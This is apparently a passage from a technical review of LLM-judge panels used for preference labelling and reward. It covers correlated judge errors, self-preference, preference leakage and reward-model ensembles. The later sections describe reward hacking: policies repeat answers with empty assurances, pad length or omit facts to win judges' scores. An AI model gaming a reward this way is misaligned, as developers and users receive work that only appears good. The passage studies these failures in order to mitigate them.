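For the imitation stage, the researchers tested whether simpler ways of using five teachers would work as well as combining their responses. Picking one of the five models at random for each prompt raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score only to 25.3. Training on all five models' responses, with five times as much data, raised it to 27.2. Using ArmoRM, a trained reward model, to select the best of the five responses gave 35.6, and combining the responses gave 43.8. Having more teachers did little by itself, and most of the gain came from selecting or combining their responses. On Arena-Hard, selecting scored only about two points lower than combining (38.6 against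 40.8).

### Whether the panel labels better than its members

In the experiment most relevant to panel labelling, Wang and colleagues changed only the labeller, keeping the same imitation-trained Llama student and the same method of sampling five responses.

| Labeller for the DPO pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |
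| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4 | 8.36 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.8 | 8.31 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.8 | 8.31 | 48.8 |
| Panel of the three | 57.2 | 8.58 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 8.76 | 44.1 |
| ArmoRM (trained reward model) | 57.8 | 8.56 | 42.3 |
| PairRM (trained reward model) | 50.2 | 8.33 | 42.2 |

DPO added 13.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the panel's labels and 13.0 with Gemma's labels alone. On Arena-Hard, Gemma's labels did slightly better than the panel's. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so a half-point difference means very little. Almost all of the second stage's gain therefore comes from running DPO on the student's own responses rather than from using three judges instead of the best one. The extra judges may add little because judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent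 ones.

A better argument for the panel, from the same results, is that nobody knew in advance that Gemma would be the best labeller. Gemma scored lowest of the three judges on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the response known to be better (80.9, against 83.2 for Qwen2 and 84.0 for Llama). A developer who chose a single judge by that test would have chosen Llama 3.1 70B and ended up 1.9 points behind the panel on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2 behind on Arena-Hard. On this evidence, using a panel helps protect developers against choosing the wrong judge.

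The panel itself scored 85.6 on RewardBench, above all its members and GPT-4o (84.6) but well below ArmoRM (90.4). Part of its lead over its members comes from selecting criteria. Without that step the panel scored 84.5, only half a point above Llama 3.1 70B, and most of the loss was in safety and reasoning. But the panel beat ArmoRM by 66.1 to 61.0 on PPE, a newer and more varied test. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned reward models too closely to RewardBench. ArmoRM's results as a labeller, best on AlpacaEval 2 but nearly worst on Arena-Hard, are consistent with this.

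### Skywork-Reward-V2: a panel that learns from people

The studies described so far use a panel of models in place of human labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two and uses the labels to train reward models instead of a policy. Its 40 million preference pairs came from more than 40 public sources and already had labels, often from a single model, so the task was largely to find and correct the bad labels.

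The first part of the process has eight rounds and covers about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 human annotators label a "gold" set under detailed guidelines, with access to search engines and language models but with responsibility for the final decision. The panel labels a larger "silver" set. Each round works as follows:

1. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
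2. They look for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. If the reward model gives the correct label a probability $p$ above 0.5, they retrieve $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, and otherwise eight. At $p = 0.7$ that makes three.
3. For each new pair, they find up to eight similar pairs in the gold set and put these, with the human labels, into the judges' prompt.
4. Each judge answers several times. The researchers first combine its own answers and then merge the results across judges.

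The judges initially included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. Later rounds added newer models, some of which could search the web.

The second part extends the process to the remaining pairs without further human work. The panel judges only pairs whose existing label conflicts with the reward model's prediction. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provides another check. About 26 million pairs were kept.

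The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the pairs that the process had rejected, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6. Many of the rejected pairs were apparently useful comparisons with the wrong label.

An ablation of the first round shows how much of this is due to the panel. Filtering new data with the panel alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial.

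Their other ablation complicates that conclusion. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their annotations improved the reward model by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had notes written by language models on what a good response should contain, and 3.2 points when they had the full guidelines, search engines and language-model assistants. The three groups of annotations covered different data, which alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. So neither the panel alone nor unaided people made a clear difference, and the large gain came from people working with models.

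Agreement with the gold labels follows the same pattern.

| Who labels the pair | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Panel with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the people who made the gold labels had used language models. The ablations compare the panel with people and with no filtering, but not with its individual members, so they don't show whether several judges were better than one. Inference costs kept the researchers from using the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at full scale, and a panel of current models might well need less human help.

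### SP²DPO: how strongly each pair should count

Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair, whether the rejected response contains dangerous advice or is only a little wordy. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep UltraFeedback's labels but have a panel decide how strongly training should enforce each one.

Three judges (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) see each pair with its label. They estimate the size of the quality gap, $m$, and their confidence that the gap is real and the label correct, $c$, both between 0 and 1. Each judge does this under three differently worded prompts, one cautious, one focused on usefulness for training and one on direct comparison. The value of $\beta$ for pair $i$ is

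$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[0.03 + 0.27 \cdot \operatorname{median}_k\,(m_{ijk}\,c_{ijk})\Big]$$

where $j$ stands for the judge and $k$ for the prompt. The median protects against a single odd answer. If one judge's three products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, the median is 0.06, whereas the mean would be 0.34. That judge's $\beta$ is therefore about 0.046. If the other two judges have medians of 0.20 and 0.40, their values are 0.084 and 0.138, and the pair's final $\beta$ is about 0.089.

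A larger $\beta$ isn't the same as a larger weight on the pair. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The pair's pull on the policy is proportional to

$$\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i \Delta)$$

At the start $\Delta = 0$, and a pair with $\beta_i = 0.3$ has ten times the gradient weight of one with 0.03. But its weight also falls faster as $\Delta$ grows. The two weights are about equal when both pairs reach a $\Delta$ of about 10, and at 20 the pair with the small $\beta_i$ has about 14 times the weight of the other. The method therefore makes the policy learn the clear cases early, but doesn't guarantee that they dominate throughout training. It also can't correct a wrong label, because $\beta_i$ never falls below 0.03. A pair that all the judges consider mislabelled still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, though less strongly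 at first.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the three students with results for the full panel.

| $\beta$ for each pair | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 4.8 | 39.0 | 30.7 |
| Random, from 0.03 to 0.3 | 6.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| Same for all pairs, best of three values | 7.5 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| Best single judge and prompt | 7.6 | 42.2 | 33.1 |
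| Panel of three judges, three prompts each | 6.8 | 41.0 | 34.2 |

The panel's values beat random values for all three students, so they probably carry some information. But they never beat ordinary DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$, and they beat the best single judge's values only on Llama. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because He and colleagues picked the best single judge and the best fixed $\beta$ for each student by their scores on the same benchmark. A developer who couldn't run that search might reasonably use the panel's values by default. As with Mixture of Agents Alignment, the panel's main advantage is that developers don't need to find the best judge.

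### What a panel costs

A panel of small models can cost less than a single large judge. In 2024, PoLL's three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while the large judge, GPT-4 Turbo, cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. Panels of large models don't have this advantage, and some procedures multiply the number of calls.

| Study | Model calls for labelling | Does it compare the panel with its own members? |
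|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues | 3 per verdict | Yes, on agreement with people |
| Arif and colleagues | 2 to 6 per verdict in the panels | Yes, on agreement with people |
| Wang and colleagues | About 80 per prompt, plus the selection of criteria | Yes, by training a policy on each set of labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Several per judge, in the second part only for disputed pairs | Not in their ablations |
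| He and colleagues | 9 per pair | Yes, by training policies, though the best single judge was chosen afterwards |

Mixture of Agents Alignment compares ten pairs in two orders, with three assessments and one final verdict each time, for a total of 80 calls. A single judge comparing the same pairs in both orders would need 20. Wang and colleagues report that their method costs 23% less than GPT-4o, but that claim covers only the data for the imitation stage, and the saving is about 15% by their dollar figures ($366 against $429).

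Human work was a significant part of Skywork's costs. Liu and colleagues estimate that human labelling cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs and $10,000 to $70,000. In their ablations, they found that this was the most valuable part of the process.

SP²DPO needed about 540,000 calls for UltraFeedback's 59,960 usable pairs, though each answer was at most 64 tokens long. Trying three fixed values of $\beta$ instead takes two extra training runs for every student. The panel's estimates don't depend on the student, so a developer who trains more models on the same data avoids more of these runs without calling the panel again.

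## How many independent opinions a panel contains

In the experiments described so far, panels usually did about as well as their best member. The classical theory of voting predicts much larger gains, but only for voters whose mistakes are independent, and language models often make the same mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns an odd number of judges choosing between two answers. Suppose they vote independently and each is right with the same probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If $p$ is below one half, a larger panel does worse.

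Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78.4% of the time:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Nine such judges would reach 90.1%.

Independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always vote the same way, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. A majority vote can also be less accurate than each judge alone. Suppose that, out of ten questions, judges A and B are both wrong on questions 1 and 4, A and C on question 2, B and C on question 3, and C alone on question 5. Each judge gets seven questions right, but the majority gets only six.

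### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes measures how much of a panel is redundant. Let each judge's error have variance $V$, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average of $k$ errors then has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[kV + k(k-1)\varphi V\big] = \frac{V}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\varphi\big]$$

The term $kV$ comes from the judges' separate errors, and the other term comes from the overlap within each pair. With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $V/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

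$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives $9/(1 + 8\times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. At that correlation, two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong on about 17% of questions, compared with 9% if they were independent.

The effective number of votes can't exceed $1/\varphi$, here about 2.6, however large the panel is. Five judges provide 1.95 effective votes, and the last four add less than a quarter of a vote.

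The formula also leaves out bias. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, split the expected squared error of an average into three parts:

$$\mu^2 + \varphi V + \frac{(1-\varphi)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average bias. Only the last term shrinks as the panel adds judges, so a bias that all the judges share remains in full. Amin and colleagues studied models that predict how a group of people would rate a comment, and found that averaging repeated answers from one model helped only a little. The answers hardly varied, so there was little noise to remove.

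### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

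To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake, grouping items by how much people agreed on them. Kohli then simulated each judge making mistakes independently at those rates, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
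| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel's majority vote scored 7 to 22 points below the prediction and did clearly worse than the best single judge on three of the four datasets. The panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, the task closest to labelling training data.

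Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels will still keep many wrong ones.

Ambiguous items, where the majority of a hundred people isn't clearly right, could explain only part of this, because the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt or making the judges' answers more random barely changed the number, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference datasets.

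### Better than which judge?

PoLL, the panel of three small models described earlier, did well compared with GPT-4. Kohli explains the apparent conflict by noting that PoLL was compared with an average judge. The main comparison was actually with one large judge that was weaker than the panel's best member, but the explanation is right in substance. A panel can beat an average or poorly chosen judge without beating its own best member. In Kohli's panel, for example, the members averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the majority vote's 72.0% was better than a developer could expect from picking one member at random.

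Finding the best judge requires correct labels for at least some examples. Kohli chose the best judge using the same items used to score the panel, which gives the single judge a small advantage.

A developer with many human labels can also train a judge on them. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted the human answers, choosing between the two versions or a tie. Each was right 44% to 50% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the human comparisons with DPO raised its accuracy from 37% to 56% when the advertisements carried no label and from 40% to 51% when they did. Both results were significantly better than a majority vote of the eight leading models.

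The eight judges didn't agree especially often (their average kappa was about 0.4), but seven of them shared a bias. They preferred the advertisement at the end of the response whether or not it was labeled, while people preferred it there only when it was labeled. So low agreement between judges is not enough to show that a vote will cancel out their mistakes. The trained model had the advantage of learning from examples of the same narrow task, so the result doesn't show that it is a better judge in general.

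### Weighting the judges

A simple vote gives a careless judge as much influence as a reliable one. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without knowing the correct answers:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the correct label.
2. For each judge, estimate how often it gives each label when each possible label is correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
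4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, whichever response is better. If the first judge prefers response A and the other two prefer B, the odds in favour of A are 9 to $1.5 \times 1.5$, or 4 to 1. The method therefore gives A an 80% probability of being the better response, although a majority vote would choose B.

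Dawid-Skene assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If two judges share a bias, they agree often, which can lead the method to overestimate their reliability and give them more weight. In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised MNLI accuracy only to 72.2%.

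Small panels can also make it hard to estimate each judge's error rates. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, had three models check company reports against accounting rules and collected human labels for the 8,837 cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of them. On weighted F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, the majority vote got 0.671 and the best single model got 0.713. Dawid-Skene tied with the majority vote, which Akasukpe and colleagues attribute to having too few judges to estimate so many error rates. A classifier that learned from human labels and also used the text of each case reached 0.817. These scores leave out the cases where the models all agreed, so they test voting where it is hardest.

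Confounder-aware aggregation, or *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that judges' mistakes are independent. It assumes that scores depend on a response's true quality and on hidden confounders, such as its length, that influence several judges at once. CARE uses the correlations between judges' scores to separate links between particular judges from the influence of a few hidden factors on many judges. For preference data, it then sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors should be roughly independent. It uses patterns across the groups to estimate how the judges score good and bad responses with and without the confounder, and from that, how likely a given response is to be good.

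The next table gives accuracy on five preference datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid-Skene | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

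Dawid-Skene is unpredictable, beating the majority vote by more than 10 points on summaries but losing to it by 15 on both PKU datasets. CARE does better than the other three rules throughout. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on a different task, predicting UltraFeedback's numerical scores. Compared with simple averaging on the same data, the reduction is about 9%.

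Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel, and that CARE faces the same limit. This seems too strong, because the effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average, and a method that can estimate a shared bias may be able to subtract it. But Kohli didn't test CARE, and Zhao and colleagues mainly compared it with other ways of combining scores, so it is unclear whether CARE would beat the best single judge.

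CARE also has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, it selects the one that produces the most agreement among the judges. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, CARE will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the selection against a small set of human ratings.

### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%.

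On the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still shared more of their errors. This is a problem for panels because developers want the most accurate judges.

These are associations, and similar reasoning may not explain all of the effect of accuracy. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. In both cases, good models would converge on the same "wrong" answer.

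Choosing judges from different companies may add little independence to a panel. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

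*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar RLHF and architectures as causes, but the correlations don't show how much each contributes. Correlations between forecasting errors also overstate how often models make the same mistakes, because two forecasters that both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss without either having made a mistake.

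Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

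### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. Strict criteria reduce it but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check responses against requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas". They measured how often each judge passed a requirement that the response had failed. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, though such mistakes were rare and 97% of its verdicts were right. For most judges the effect was much smaller, and on the instruction-following test it was statistically significant for only two of the 12.

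The bias was considerably stronger when judges compared two responses directly, as many panels do to label preference pairs. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Judge quality mattered more than the number of families in reducing it.

Much of what earlier studies called self-preference may be uncertainty. A model that fails a mathematics problem may not recognise a correct solution either, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave its own 28%, slightly less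 than it gave the others. Across four earlier experimental designs, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

The remaining self-preference is real, particularly among larger Qwen models. Removing a judge's own responses from the data prevents self-preference in the strict sense, but this is only a partial remedy because it doesn't help the judge recognise the right answer to a question it can't solve.

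### Preference leakage and benchmark scores

A judge can also favour a student that learned from data the judge generated. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

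The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini had a score of 23.6%, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. Students of GPT-4o and Llama had a score close to zero. This doesn't rule out bias, because two judges with the same preferences would produce a score of zero even if both favoured the same student.

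| How the judge was related to the training data (Mistral students) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its responses wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| It only labelled preference pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to panel labelling and shows a fairly small effect. A model picks up far more of another model's style by imitating its responses than by learning from its choices.

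The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' responses when asked, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This is consistent with *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which found that response style and a judge's later training both affect self-preference.

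Many results in this field rely on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, usually with a GPT-4 model as the judge. Leakage could inflate the scores of any student that learned to imitate GPT-4's responses, directly or through another model. Comparisons between students whose data came from the same models are safer, because the bias should affect them about equally. There is little direct evidence from public leaderboards. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4 through their training data, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on a leaderboard with human voters.

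Simple instructions don't stop a judge from favoring related students. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student than wrongly preferred its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to counter the bias. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Choosing an unrelated judge would be simpler, but developers rarely disclose every model whose text they trained on, so outsiders often can't tell which judges are unrelated.

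## Training against a panel's scores

A panel's score can serve directly as the reward during training. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score highly only because the judges are wrong, so a rare mistake can become common. When a panel instead labels a fixed dataset, the responses already exist, so its mistakes affect only the pairs it mislabels.

Suppose a panel overrates 1% of a policy's responses so badly that they score higher than all the others. About 2% of randomly sampled pairs would contain such a response. If a developer uses best-of-n sampling, generating 100 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, that response will be an overrated one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make overrated responses even more frequent, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have moved towards high scores.

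Training also amplifies small errors in the panel's scores, because the best policy under the RLHF objective depends on $e^{r/\beta}$. If the panel overrates a response by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the error multiplies that response's probability by about 148. With a weaker KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the loss in true quality depends on this exponential factor, which is why weakening the KL penalty makes reward hacking worse.

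A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work when a policy is trained against its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only somewhat better than judges that didn't. But policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon got worse by gpt-oss-120b's scores while their training reward kept rising. A policy trained against a reasoning judge scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but it had learned to earn high scores without doing what the user asked. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. So training against one judge can uncover weaknesses that other judges share, although these judges were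 not very independent, since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the Qwen3 judge was trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b.

### Mean, minimum or disagreement penalty

Developers can try to make a panel's score harder to exploit by changing how they combine the judges' scores. In this invented example, three judges score four responses from 1 to 10. The last column subtracts a disagreement penalty of 0.1 times the variance of the three scores.

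| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

With D set aside for now, the mean picks A, which two judges overrate. The minimum picks B, and the penalty picks C, the best of the three. If Judge 3 had instead been mistaken about A, the mean would have been right and the more cautious rules wrong.

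With D included, all three rules pick it, although it is the worst response. All the judges overrate D by the same amount, so its lowest score is as high as the others and there is no disagreement to penalise. No formula that uses only these scores can distinguish D from a good response that deserves three 8s.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. For $k$ judges with scores $r_i$, the cautious score is

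$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. Response A gets 6.6 at $\beta = 10$ and 4.1 at $\beta = 1$. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is normally distributed, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The mean is therefore reasonable when a strong KL penalty already keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the minimum suits judges that might be wrong by any amount.

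Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty. With scores on a ten-point scale and $\beta = 0.1$, the variance version would put response A far below zero, although its lowest score is 3. Developers would therefore have to rescale the scores or choose the penalty by testing. Estimates of disagreement from small panels are also poor. Under Hahami and colleagues' formula, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% with five members and 100% with three.

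### Early ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tested these rules on reward model ensembles, which are sets of reward models whose scores are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. They studied overoptimization, a form of reward hacking in which the small models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls.

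With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over an average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The minimum and the penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did with the flipped labels.

PPO was harder to control. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also took a small KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$. With a single reward model, $\beta$ had to be 0.2, and the resulting policy did considerably worse. With flipped labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean, because the mean let the policy move towards responses that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew only about 20%.

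Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models beat the supervised policy in 85.3% of cases with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on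 the same human labels, which may inflate all three. The rule for combining an ensemble's scores mattered little, though taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules.

Even separately pretrained ensembles missed some kinds of reward hacking completely:

- When they trained for helpfulness, the share of responses in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post.
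- When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes by saying less.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about responses close to their training data, but can all make the same mistake on responses further away. This helps explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Their randomly flipped labels contain no consistent pattern for all five models to learn, whereas human labels can contain one. In the Reddit data, for example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified this preference until the summaries doubled in length.

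Reward models in an ensemble can also have different baselines, a problem that panels of prompted judges mostly avoid. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than another does. The ensemble's minimum score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

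### Four evaluators from different families

The members of those early ensembles had the same architecture and learned from the same labels. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied panel. In their method, RLME, evaluators answer a general question about each response, such as "Is the answer correct?", and the log-probability of "yes" is the reward. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems without showing it or the evaluators the correct answers.

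With the policy serving as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on the correct answers. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be right.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy learned new patterns of empty reasoning to which most of the evaluators gave high scores.

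This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than it may seem, because averaging log-probabilities gives a single low score a lot of influence. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%. A response that only some evaluators accepted would therefore have earned much less.

In separate runs, including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable with answers included for 10% of the problems, and even 1% prevented the collapse, though accuracy declined slightly. The experiment used small models and one narrow task, so with a panel of leading models, accuracy might take much longer to collapse.

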